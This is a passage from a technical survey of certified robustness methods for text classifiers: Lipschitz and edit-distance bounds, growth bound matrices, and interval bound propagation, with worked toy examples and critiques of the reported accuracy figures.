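The largest whole number $k$ that satisfies this is a certified radius. In the toy classifier, the three swaps change the margin by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, whatever the other words are, so $G = 0.6$. The review's margin is 0.9, and 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the radius is 1. This radius is exact, because no single swap flips the label but "amusing" and "tepid" together do.

The same calculation can also understate the true radius. If the toy classifier's constant were −0.65 instead of −0.9, the review's margin would be 1.15. The two most damaging swaps would lower it by 1.1, so no pair could flip the label. The certified radius would still be 1, because 1.15/0.6 is about 1.9, which rounds down to 1. The calculation assumes that every edit lowers the margin by 0.6, as the worst one does, although the attacker can replace "warm" only once.

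$G$ has to hold at every reachable text, not just the original. In the earlier example, swaps A and B raise a margin of 0.9 by 0.1 and 0.2 separately but lower it to −0.3 together. Measuring the changes only at the original review would give $G = 0.2$ and wrongly certify four edits. Once B is in place, A lowers the margin by 1.4, from 1.1 to −0.3. The correct $G$ is therefore at least 1.4, and since 0.9/1.4 is below 1, the method certifies no edits for this review.

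With more than two classes, each rival class needs its own bound on how much one edit can change the predicted class's lead over it, and the closest rival is not always the one that could overtake in the fewest edits. Suppose the predicted class leads one rival by 0.9 and another by 1.3, and an edit can change the first lead by at most 0.3 and the second by at most 0.6. The second rival could overtake after three edits, while the first would need at least three to draw level. The certified radius is the smallest radius over all rivals, which is 2 in this case.

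### Measuring the distance between texts

Finding $G$ by running the classifier on every text would defeat the purpose. The alternative is to derive it from the network's weights, using Lipschitz constants. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if

$$\|f(u)-f(v)\| \le K\,\|u-v\| \quad\text{for all } u, v.$$

For about a decade, researchers have used such constants to certify image classifiers. An image is a fixed-length list of numbers, so the distance between two images is easy to define. A text is a sequence of discrete symbols whose length changes with each insertion or deletion, so subtracting one text from another makes no sense.

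*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) solves this for convolutional networks that process text one character at a time. Its method, LipsLev, uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. "Film" and "films" are one edit apart, while "warm" and "tepid" are five apart, so a certificate for one or two character edits covers typing errors but few synonym swaps.

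The Levenshtein distance compares strings, but after the first layer the network holds sequences of vectors. The researchers therefore needed a distance that works at every layer, and chose the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty), which other researchers introduced in 2004 for comparing sequences in databases. It aligns two sequences as cheaply as possible. Replacing vector $a$ with vector $b$ costs $\|a-b\|$, and inserting or deleting a vector costs its length. If $A$ starts with $a_1$ and continues with $A'$, and $B$ starts with $b_1$ and continues with $B'$, then

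$$d(A,B) = \min\{\,\|a_1\| + d(A',B),\;\; \|b_1\| + d(A,B'),\;\; \|a_1-b_1\| + d(A',B')\,\}.$$

When one sequence runs out, the lengths of the vectors left in the other are added to the distance. In the toy classifier, "a funny, warm film" has the embeddings 0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and "an amusing, tepid film" has 0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The alignment with the smallest total replaces 1.0 with 0.5 and 0.8 with 0.2, for a distance of 1.1. If each symbol is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and a vector's length is defined as its largest entry, every edit adds exactly 1 and the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

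### One factor per layer

The classifiers in LipsLev look up an embedding for each character, pass the sequence through one or more convolutional layers, add up the resulting vectors over all positions, and compute the scores from the sum. For two texts $P$ and $Q$, the main theorem states that the lead $g$ of class $y$ over class $z$ satisfies

$$|g(P)-g(Q)| \le \|w_y-w_z\|_r \cdot \prod_{i=1}^{l} M(\mathcal{K}^{(i)}) \cdot M(E)\cdot d_{\text{Lev}}(P,Q).$$

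$G$ is everything in front of the distance, and it's easiest to read from right to left. $M(E)$ limits how far one edit can move the embedded text. It is the larger of the longest embedding's length and the greatest distance between two embeddings, because an edit may be an insertion, a deletion or a replacement.

$M(\mathcal{K}^{(i)})$ is the factor for convolutional layer $i$. A filter that spans $q$ characters has one weight matrix for each of its $q$ slots. As the filter slides along the text, a changed character passes through every slot once, so the layer multiplies the total change by at most the sum of the $q$ matrix norms. The norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. Neither the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, nor the sum over positions can increase the change. The last factor measures the difference between the final weights of the two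 classes, with the norm $r$ chosen to match the norm used for the vectors.

For example, suppose $M(E)$ is 2, a single filter layer has three slots with norms of 0.5 each, and the final factor is 0.2. Then $G = 0.2 \times 1.5 \times 2 = 0.6$, and a text with a lead of 0.9 has a certified radius of 1. The classifier has to run only once, because the constants depend on the weights and not on the text. (The paper rounds $m/G$ down to get the radius. When the ratio is a whole number, the final edit could produce an exact tie, but with real-valued scores this hardly ever happens.)

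The proof would also work with whole words as the symbols. For substitutions alone, $M(E)$ would shrink to the greatest distance between a word and any of its allowed substitutes. The common rule that accepts only substitutes within an embedding distance of 0.5 would therefore cap $M(E)$ at 0.5. Abad Rocamora and colleagues experimented only with characters.

### Training for a small constant

With ordinary training, the constants are far too large to prove that a prediction is robust. On SST-2, the film-review sentences from earlier sections, $G$ was between 129 and 2,850, depending on the norm. Even at the smallest value, a sentence would need a margin above 129 for the bound to guarantee that a single edit leaves its prediction unchanged.

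One way to reduce $G$ is to add it to the training objective as a penalty. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared this with a stricter method, which divides each layer's output by that layer's constant throughout training so that $G$ cannot exceed 1. The results below use 1,000 validation sentences and the Euclidean norm.

| Training on SST-2 | Clean accuracy | $G$ | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
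| No penalty | 87.2% | 129.1 | 0.0% |
| Penalty weight 0.001 | 86.2% | 37.7 | 0.0% |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 81.6% | 8.8 | 0.1% |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 57.5% | 0.1 | 34.1% |
| Every layer scaled to constant 1 | 66.6% | 1.0 | 7.2% |

A weak penalty leaves the classifier accurate but impossible to certify, while a strong one makes it give nearly the same answer for every input. With a different norm, the strongest penalty gave 56.2% clean accuracy and 55.7% certified accuracy. That certified accuracy was the highest in the whole experiment, but the classifier is nearly useless, because always guessing the more common label also scores 55.7%.

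Dividing by the constants helps only if the network is trained under that restriction. Dividing after training would shrink the margin and $G$ by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. The usual training objective rewards large margins, and an unrestricted network can enlarge them by enlarging its weights, which also raises $G$. With $G$ held at 1 during training, the network can raise its margins only by separating the classes better.

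### How much LipsLev can prove

The main experiments used one convolutional layer and four datasets. For one character edit, the researchers measured exact robust accuracy by running the classifier on every reachable text, up to 85,686 versions of a single news item. This took too long for two edits, so the only upper bound on robust accuracy there comes from an attack. For each dataset, the table gives the results for the norm with the highest clean accuracy.

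| Dataset | Clean accuracy | One edit: exact robust accuracy | One edit: certified | Two edits: under attack | Two edits: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (review sentences) | 70.0% | 48.8% | 14.6% | 30.7% | 0.7% |
| Fake-News (articles) | 100.0% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 76.0% | 68.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |

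On AG-News, 62.07% of the texts withstand any one edit, and LipsLev certifies 38.80% of all the texts. More than a third of the robust texts go uncertified, and the only reason is that the bound is loose. The share of texts that withstand any two edits is between 13.93% and 46.47%. Interval bounds, the main alternative, certified 29.1% of AG-News texts at one edit but 61.5% of IMDB reviews, so LipsLev is not always the tighter method.

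LipsLev is faster than the complete check, taking about a hundredth of a second per text on AG-News, compared with 29 seconds. On Fake-News the complete check took more than 16 minutes per article, so the table covers only 50 articles. Only LipsLev could handle 1,000 articles and larger numbers of edits. With one of the norms, it certified 88.9% of those articles at one edit, 24.1% at five and 4.3% at ten.

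Longer texts were easier to certify. On AG-News, the certified texts averaged 259 characters and the others 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a long text, and the complete check showed the same tendency, so long texts do seem more robust. The network's design probably contributes too. It sums features over all positions, so a long text can build up a large margin while $G$ stays at 1.

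The restriction lowered clean accuracy on the SST-2 validation sentences by about 20 points. The final SST-2 classifier reached 70%, only about 14 points better than always guessing the more common label. Adding more convolutional layers, which usually helps an ordinary network, lowered both clean and certified accuracy. The researchers think the training signal fades as it passes back through layers that can't amplify it, a problem already known from image classifiers with the same restriction.

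### Why multiplying the layers loosens the bound

LipsLev relies on the general rule that if one function stretches distances by a factor of at most $K_1$ and the next by at most $K_2$, applying both in sequence stretches them by at most $K_1K_2$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the field and gives the resulting bound for a plain network as the product of the constants of all its layers and activation functions.

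The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants equals the network's true constant only if the layers all stretch the same direction. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For ten layers alternating this way, the product is 1,024 and the true constant is still 1.

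Activation functions also make the bound looser. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope is 0 wherever its input is negative, and the product of the layers' constants doesn't account for this. Luo and colleagues show that the correct constants are ¼ for the sigmoid function and ½ for softmax, where earlier papers had used 1 for both. Using the correct sigmoid constant lowers the bound for a network with ten sigmoid layers by a factor of about a million.

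Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raise the bound further. If the layer has constant $K$, the sum has a constant of at most $1+K$. Twelve such blocks with $K = 1$ give a bound of $2^{12}$, or 4,096. Transformers have two skip connections in every layer.

### Attention has no global constant

Attention in transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. It computes a score for each pair of words by multiplying their vectors together, then uses the scores to weight the vectors. When the vectors are larger, a small change to the input changes the scores more, and a given change in the scores changes the output more.

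For example, take three words with the one-number embeddings 0, $a$ and $-a$, and use these numbers directly for the scores and for the values to be averaged. The first word gives equal weight to all three, so its output is 0. If its embedding moves slightly, its output moves $(1+2a^2)/3$ times as far. This ratio is 1 for $a = 1$, 67 for $a = 10$ and 6,667 for $a = 100$, so no single constant bounds it for every $a$.

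In practice the embeddings can't grow without limit. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs, so a finite constant always exists. The trouble is its size. For word vectors of length at most $\delta$ and a text of $n$ words, Luo and colleagues quote the following bound on one attention head, which Castin and others proved in 2024:

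$$\sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2\,\delta^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

Here $W_V$ is the weight matrix that produces the values, and $A$ combines the weights that produce the scores. Even if both have norm 1, the bound for a 200-word text is 55 when $\delta = 1$ and about 4,900 when $\delta = 10$. Over twelve layers, a bound of 55 per layer multiplies to roughly $10^{21}$, which is far larger than any margin.

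Recent work takes two approaches. One is to calculate a tighter bound for standard attention. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) uses the actual attention weights instead of assuming the worst possible ones. If $p$ is the list of weights that one word gives to all the others, it affects the bound through the norm of the matrix $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$. Attention is most sensitive when two words share the weight equally, which gives a norm of ½. The norm is 1/200 when 200 words share the weight equally, and close to 0 when one word has nearly all of it.

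A bound that uses the attention weights at one text applies only close to that text. A word swap moves an embedding a finite distance, and the attention weights may change along the way. Certifying a swap would require bounding those weights along the whole path from the old embedding to the new one.

The other approach is to change the architecture. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that a rescaled form of attention has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if all its inputs have norm 1, and trains transformers whose overall constant stays below a chosen limit. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) designs layers that keep the constant within a limit by construction, and studies which functions a network of such layers can still approximate.

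These results concern distances between vectors, but a certificate for text must also account for how an edit to the text changes those vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that most transformers split text into tokens, and changing a single character can alter the split, so one edit may replace several tokens. Nobody has a Lipschitz constant for tokenization. Transformers that read single characters avoid this step, but they perform poorly on tasks such as classifying film reviews. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial from October 2026, still describes LipsLev as a first step for language.

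*WARP* (2026) repairs a trained transformer by adjusting an inner layer until a chosen set of misclassified texts gets the right label with a margin of at least $\gamma$. Each repaired text then keeps its label as long as its representation at that layer moves by less than $\gamma/(2L)$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the few layers that follow. This certifies the label against small changes in the representation, but not against word substitutions, because *WARP* doesn't bound how far swapping a word can move the representation.

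### One bound for each pair of coordinates

A single constant treats all directions alike, although a network may react strongly to one coordinate of an embedding and hardly at all to another. Bouri and Saoud therefore use a growth bound matrix (GBM), which has one entry for each pair of an output and an input coordinate. For a function $F$, it is any matrix $\mathcal{M}$ such that

$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right| \le \mathcal{M}_{ij}\quad\text{for every input } x \text{ in the allowed region}.$$

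If the input changes by $\delta$, their first proposition then limits the change in each output:

$$|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)| \le \sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

The proof uses the mean value theorem, which states that the total change equals the distance multiplied by the slope at some point along the way. The slope is at most $\mathcal{M}_{ij}$ everywhere, so the total change is at most $\mathcal{M}_{ij}$ times the distance.

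In the toy classifier every entry is 1, because the score is the sum of the embeddings. The three swaps change the embeddings by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, so the score can fall by at most 1.2. The smallest possible margin is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, which matches the complete table in the first section. The matrix also bounds each edit separately, while dividing by a single $G$ treats every edit as if it could change the score by the largest amount.

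Bouri and Saoud add that the largest entry of $\mathcal{M}$ is a Lipschitz constant of the network. This is true only if an input change is measured by summing the absolute changes in all coordinates. The toy classifier is a counterexample when the measure is the largest change in any coordinate. Substituting "amusing" and "tepid" changes no coordinate by more than 0.6 but lowers the score by 1.1. The error doesn't affect the proposition, but using that constant with the wrong distance would give false certificates.

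For a convolutional network, each entry is the largest absolute weight connecting the input coordinate to the feature, across all the filter slots the coordinate can pass through. For S4, a state space model that processes text in order with linear updates, the derivatives are constant and the matrix is exact for one step. For an LSTM, the method first finds the range of values each gate can take, then bounds the derivatives using known limits, such as ¼ for the slope of the sigmoid.

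During training, the sum of all the entries becomes a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \beta\sum_{i,j}\mathcal{M}_{ij},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\beta$ sets the balance. On IMDB, the penalty reduced the sum from 96.5 to 45.3 for an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, and from 10,475 to 4,010 for a convolutional network.

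### From the matrix to a certificate

The proposition is sound, but it doesn't by itself certify a text. The matrix limits the features that the network computes, which a final layer then turns into scores. Certifying a text would require multiplying each feature's limit by the difference between the two classes' final weights for that feature, adding up the results, and comparing the total with the text's margin.

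Leaving the final layer out of the penalty also weakens it. Suppose training halves every weight and bias in a convolutional layer with ReLU and doubles the weights of the final layer. The scores, margins and robustness stay the same, but the penalty falls by half. The fall from 10,475 to 4,010 may therefore reflect lower sensitivity, a change of scale, or both. A change of scale is unlikely to explain all of it, because the training uses weight decay, which discourages large final weights.

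For LSTMs the gap is larger. Bouri and Saoud compute the matrix only for the last cell in each direction. The forward pass ends at the last word and the backward pass at the first, so the matrix bounds the direct effect of only those two words. A swap at word 50 of a 200-word review passes through 150 more cells before it reaches the forward output, and a full bound would have to cover all of them. If each step could enlarge a change by 5%, 150 steps could enlarge it about 1,500 times, but if each step shrank it by 5%, almost nothing would remain. The matrix for one cell isn't enough to determine which of these happens over a whole text.

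Despite these gaps, Bouri and Saoud report "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB. They define the measure as accuracy under a specific attack, in this case a particle swarm attack. The figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the paper reports no lower bound.

### What the growth bound matrix does achieve

As a training method, the penalty looks strong. The table compares it with interval training, which optimises a certificate directly, on IMDB reviews.

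| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Under PWWS | Under the genetic attack | Under particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| CNN, interval | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| CNN, GBM | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| LSTM, ordinary | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| LSTM, interval | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| LSTM, GBM | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |

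The GBM networks lose no clean accuracy, while interval training lowers the CNN's by eight points. They also train faster. One pass through the IMDB data took the LSTM 25 seconds with GBM and almost five minutes with interval training. The gains were smaller for S4, which kept between 43% and 53% accuracy under three attacks.

The most striking result is for BERT. In a test on 500 IMDB reviews, TextFooler lowered the GBM version's accuracy only from 92.1% to 90.6%, while ordinary BERT's fell to 10.3%. The theory gives little support for this result. Bouri and Saoud describe using a pretrained BERT as the embedding layer for the networks they penalise, and a matrix for the later layers doesn't limit how far one swapped word can move BERT's output vectors.

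Bouri and Saoud attribute the gains to low sensitivity, which they say makes it hard for an attack to find effective substitutions. Fewer such substitutions may exist, or the search may only have less to guide it. When a classifier's scores hardly move, TextFooler ranks the words poorly, even if some combination of swaps still flips the label. Checking every combination of two or three swaps on a sample of reviews, as Yang and colleagues did for ordinary classifiers, would help to separate the two explanations. Interval training leaves less of this uncertainty, though the table doesn't show it. For Jia and colleagues' similar CNN, certified accuracy was within a point of accuracy under attack, so the figure under attack is close to the true robust accuracy.

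### Adding curvature

A limit on the slope ignores how fast the slope changes. In June 2026, Bouri and colleagues added a limit on the second derivatives, which they call a smooth growth bound tensor (S-GBT). It has one entry for each output and each pair of input coordinates:

$$\left|\frac{\partial^2 F_i}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}(x)\right| \le \mathcal{T}_{ijk}.$$

The second derivative for a pair of coordinates describes how a change in one alters the effect of the other. This makes it a natural way to treat swaps that do little alone and a lot together. The main proposition combines the two limits:

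$$|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)| \le \sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac12\sum_{j,k}\mathcal{T}_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

According to the paper, this gives tighter certificates. It can't, because the first sum is already a valid limit by itself, as the 2025 paper proved, and the second sum is never negative. Adding it can only loosen the bound. With one input, $\mathcal{M} = 2$, $\mathcal{T} = 1$ and a change of 0.5, the older bound is $2 \times 0.5 = 1.0$ and the new one is $1.0 + \tfrac12 \times 0.25 = 1.125$. (These numbers are an illustration and don't come from the paper.)

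Curvature tightens the bound if it is combined with the actual slope at the original text instead of the largest slope anywhere. If the slope there is 0.2, the output can change by at most $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.225$, less than a quarter of the older bound. The proof in the paper starts with this expression but then replaces the actual slope with its global limit, which loses the improvement.

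This repair would work for an LSTM cell, whose functions are all smooth, but not for the paper's convolutional network. That network uses max-pooling, which keeps only each filter's strongest response, so its slope jumps whenever a different part of the text produces the strongest response. For example, the function $\max(x,-x)$ has zero curvature on both sides of 0, and at $x = -1$ its value is 1 and its slope is −1. The repaired bound would predict a value of exactly −1 at $x = 1$, but the true value is 1. Bouri and colleagues derive their formula for regions where the strongest response stays in the same place, and a word swap can easily leave such a region. They recommend smooth activations and average pooling in their discussion of limitations, but their own network combines a smooth activation with max-pooling.

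The training objective adds a second penalty, the sum of all the entries of $\mathcal{T}$, to the one on $\mathcal{M}$. This second penalty may still be useful in practice even though the proposition isn't, since it should be harder to push an input across a decision boundary when the network has small slopes and little curvature. For LSTMs, the penalty again covers only the last cell in each direction.

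### Two ways of counting accuracy

Bouri and colleagues report large gains over GBM. The biggest is on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics, where the convolutional network's accuracy under the particle swarm attack rises from 67.3% to 90.7%. The paper again calls this certified accuracy, although it was measured under an attack.

The same network's accuracy under attack is 90.7%, higher than its clean accuracy of 63.3%, because the two figures are measured on different texts. Bouri and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts that the classifier had already labelled correctly, and 90.7% of those labels stayed correct. As a share of all texts, accuracy under attack is about 90.7% of 63.3%, or 57.4%.

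The GBM paper describes its sample as 1,000 randomly chosen test texts and doesn't mention removing the ones the classifier got wrong. If its figures are shares of all texts, GBM is ahead in all twelve comparisons. The S-GBT figures below are the published clean accuracy multiplied by the published survival rate, a conversion that neither paper makes.

| Data and network | PWWS: S-GBT | PWWS: GBM | Genetic: S-GBT | Genetic: GBM | Swarm: S-GBT | Swarm: GBM |
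|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 63.8% | 76.3% | 65.9% | 76.6% | 73.3% | 84.3% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 76.1% | 76.8% | 75.7% | 77.8% | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| Yahoo, CNN | 56.1% | 66.2% | 56.3% | 66.1% | 57.4% | 67.3% |
| Yahoo, LSTM | 58.4% | 67.0% | 58.1% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 68.6% |

Converting the GBM figures to survival rates instead hardly changes the ranking. On Yahoo, the GBM network kept 67.3 of every 72.8 correct answers under the particle swarm attack, or 92.4%, against 90.7% for S-GBT. By this measure, GBM leads in eleven of the twelve comparisons. S-GBT is slightly ahead in the other, which is the LSTM on IMDB under PWWS.

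All of this depends on the GBM paper having measured accuracy under attack over every sampled text, not just those classified correctly before the attack. Its figures for interval training suggest that it did. It reports 75.9% accuracy under attack and 81.7% clean accuracy for the interval-trained CNN, very close to the 75.0% and 81% that Jia and colleagues measured over all texts. If the 75.9% covered only texts classified correctly before the attack, the network's accuracy under attack over all texts would be only 62%, well below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues could certify for theirs.

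On a common scale, the published figures show no advantage for Bouri and colleagues' method under the particle swarm attack. They report one and attribute it to the curvature penalty, because that attack searches for swaps that work in combination. The idea is reasonable, but testing it would require training the same network with and without the penalty, at similar clean accuracy, and attacking the same texts.

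## Bounding all substitutions at once: interval propagation

A per-edit bound assumes that every substitution does as much damage as the worst one, so it soon fails to guarantee the prediction when an attacker may replace every word in a review. Interval bound propagation computes a single lower limit on the margin that holds for every combination of allowed substitutions. Researchers first used it on image classifiers, and Jia and colleagues adapted it to word substitutions in 2019.

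### A box around each word

The method starts with a range for every coordinate of every embedding. If $\phi(w)_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the embedding of word $w$, the limits at position $i$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j.$$

Together these ranges form the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the original word and all its substitutes. Each later layer takes a lower and an upper limit for each input number and computes new limits for each output number.

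A unit in an affine layer computes $a^\top z + b$, a weighted sum plus a constant. The sum is largest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits. In terms of midpoints and half-widths,

$$\mu = a^\top\,\frac{\ell+u}{2} + b, \qquad r = |a|^\top\,\frac{u-\ell}{2},$$

and the output lies between $\mu - r$ and $\mu + r$. Activation functions such as ReLU and the sigmoid never decrease, so their output lies between $\sigma(\ell)$ and $\sigma(u)$.

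LSTMs and attention also multiply pairs of uncertain numbers. The largest and smallest products occur when both numbers are at a limit, so checking the four products of their limits is enough. The upper limit of an attention weight comes from setting that word's score to its maximum and all other scores to their minimum.

If the final lower limit of the margin is above zero, no combination of allowed substitutions can flip the prediction. Calculating this limit takes little more computation than running the classifier. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 film reviews in five seconds, while a genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

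In the toy classifier, "funny" or "amusing" contributes between 0.5 and 1.0, "warm" or "tepid" between 0.2 and 0.8, and "film" or "movie" between −0.1 and 0. The sum lies between 0.6 and 1.8, and subtracting 0.9 gives a margin between −0.3 and 0.9. The lower limit is negative, so the review gets no certificate. This is correct, because "an amusing, tepid movie" has a margin of −0.3. If the constant were −0.5 instead of −0.9, the lower limit would be 0.1 and the certificate would cover all eight texts. A per-edit bound would still cover only two of the three swaps, because the original margin would be 1.3, the largest change from one swap is 0.6, and 1.3/0.6 is about 2.2.

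### Why the limits are too wide

The limits are exact for the toy classifier because each uncertain number enters the sum once. In a deeper network, the same number reaches a unit by several routes, and intervals don't record that the values arriving by those routes depend on each other. Suppose two hidden units both equal $z$, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the interval calculation gives a range from −2 to 2 because it allows one unit to be 1 while the other is −1.

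The box has the same fault before the first layer. If a word has the embedding (0, 0) and its only substitute has (1, 1), the box is a square that also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), where there are no words. A unit that subtracts the second coordinate from the first outputs 0 for both words, but its interval runs from −1 to 1.

Depth makes this worse. A layer that rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees gives each output weights of magnitude about 0.71 on both inputs, so the interval widths grow by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at every such layer. Eight of these layers make a full turn and return every input to its starting value, but the final intervals are 16 times as wide as the first. The product of Lipschitz constants would be exact here, because rotations preserve distances.

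### Training on the worst case

Jia and colleagues made the limits useful by training the network on them. Interval propagation gives an upper limit $u^{\text{final}}$ on the classification loss over all allowed substitutions, and the training objective mixes it with the ordinary loss $f$:

$$(1-\kappa)\, f + \kappa\, u^{\text{final}}.$$

For the IMDB networks, $\kappa$ rose to 0.8. The boxes also started at zero size and grew to full size during training. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered the CNN's certified accuracy on development data from 72.5% to 67.6%, and the LSTM's from 62.5% to 43.7%.

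Training with the worst-case loss tightens the bound because this loss penalizes interval width, which the ordinary loss does not. In the subtraction example, the weights 1 and −1 contribute nothing to the prediction but add 4 to the interval's width. Shrinking both weights reduces the worst-case loss and leaves the output unchanged, so training removes the pair.

Training also changes the embeddings, because Jia and colleagues put a trainable layer between the pretrained embeddings and the boxes. The network can then move words so that a box fits each group of substitutes more closely. With robust training, the boxes became narrower for 78.2% of the words that have substitutes, compared with 54.5% under ordinary training. Without this layer, or with the boxes drawn before it, no CNN exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy.

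This has a drawback, because cancellation is often useful. A network may detect a fine distinction by subtracting two nearly equal features, and the interval objective penalises that just as it penalises the useless pair. The robust CNN reached only 86% clean accuracy on its training data, less than the ordinary CNN's 89% on unseen reviews. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the robustness requirement itself rather than from loose bounds, since a classifier that must treat "warm" and "tepid" alike loses information.

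### What was proved and what was measured

Interval training brought the CNN's certified accuracy on IMDB to within one percentage point of its accuracy under attack (see the first section). The gap was also small for Jia and colleagues' other networks and on SNLI, where accuracy under the genetic attack again reached 75%.

| Data and network | Ordinary: under attack | Ordinary: certified | Augmentation: under attack | Augmentation: certified | Interval: under attack | Interval: certified |
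|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6% | 0.8% | 34.6% | 3.5% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9% | 0.1% | 35.2% | 0.3% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9% | 0.0% | 33.0% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5% | 2.3% | 68.5% | 7.7% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3% | 1.4% | 70.8% | 1.4% | 73.7% | 72.4% |

On SNLI the attacker could change only the second sentence of each pair, which is short, so random augmentation covers much more of the sentences the attacker could produce. Under attack, the attention model trained with augmentation comes within three points of the one trained with interval bounds, but almost none of its robustness is provable.

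The LSTM does worst on IMDB, probably because its limits widen as they pass through one step per word. Training can overcome this on a simple task. Jia and colleagues built a task in which the label depends only on whether the first and last words match, and let the attacker replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. An LSTM learned to ignore the middle words and reached 100% certified accuracy on texts of up to ten words.

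When an attack succeeded against the robust CNN, the model's confidence in the right label had usually been low before any words were swapped. It was above 70% in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary CNN. Attacks on the robust CNN either succeeded after a couple of swaps or failed, so almost none succeeded through the long chains of small changes that defeat ordinary networks.

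The crude rule from the first section, which merges all words linked by chains of substitutes, gives a similar guarantee. When Dong and colleagues tested it on IMDB, clean and robust accuracy were both 71.3%. Compared with this rule, interval training raises guaranteed accuracy by only about three points, but raises clean accuracy by about ten.

Dong and colleagues also measured the interval-trained CNN's accuracy at 69.5% under the PWWS attack, below the certified 74.2%. The two figures are consistent because the attack could use words that the certificate didn't cover. Jia and colleagues certified only substitutions that a language model scored as plausible in context. The genetic attack was restricted to the same substitutions, but the PWWS attack was not.

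### Training on a tighter shape without a proof

Dong and colleagues object to the box because of the empty space it takes in, which grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Their method, ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination), uses the convex hull of the substitutes instead. This is the set of all weighted averages

$$\hat v = \sum_j w_j\, v_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1,$$

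where the $v_j$ are the embeddings of the original word and its substitutes. For the two words at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the hull is the line between them, and the unit that subtracts one coordinate from the other gives 0 everywhere on it.

At each training step, ASCC runs ten steps of gradient ascent on the weights $w_j$ to find the most damaging mixture, then trains the network to withstand it. Most mixtures correspond to no real word, so a penalty pushes the weights towards a single substitute. Without the penalty, the CNN's accuracy under PWWS was 61.6% instead of 75.7%.

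| IMDB network | Training | Clean accuracy | Under the genetic attack | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Interval | 81.0% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| CNN | ASCC | 81.7% | 78.2% | 76.2% |
| LSTM | Interval | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| LSTM | ASCC | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

ASCC is ahead in every column, and it also works on BERT, whose accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2% while clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%. But ASCC gives no guarantee for any text, because gradient ascent can miss the worst mixture. Surviving it is the same kind of evidence as surviving an attack. The ASCC-trained LSTM's 79.0% is therefore an upper bound on its robust accuracy, with no certified lower bound. For the interval-trained LSTM, robust accuracy under the filtered lists lies between 63.0% and 64.7%. The ASCC network is probably more robust, given the large gap between the two under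 both attacks, but there is no certificate to confirm this.

### When any word may go anywhere

The box works only because each word's list of allowed substitutes is short. If an attacker may put any word in any position, every position gets the same box around the whole vocabulary. The calculation then gives the same limits for a positive and a negative review of the same length, so it can't certify both reviews' different labels. No other method could either, because the attacker can turn one review into the other.

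Capping the number of changes makes the question sensible again. For example, we might ask whether replacing any two words in a review with any others could change its predicted label. Plain boxes can't express the cap, because any position might be one of the two, so the boxes at every position have to widen. One workaround is to widen only the chosen positions and repeat the proof for each choice, which takes 200 proofs for one change in a 200-word review and 19,900 for two.

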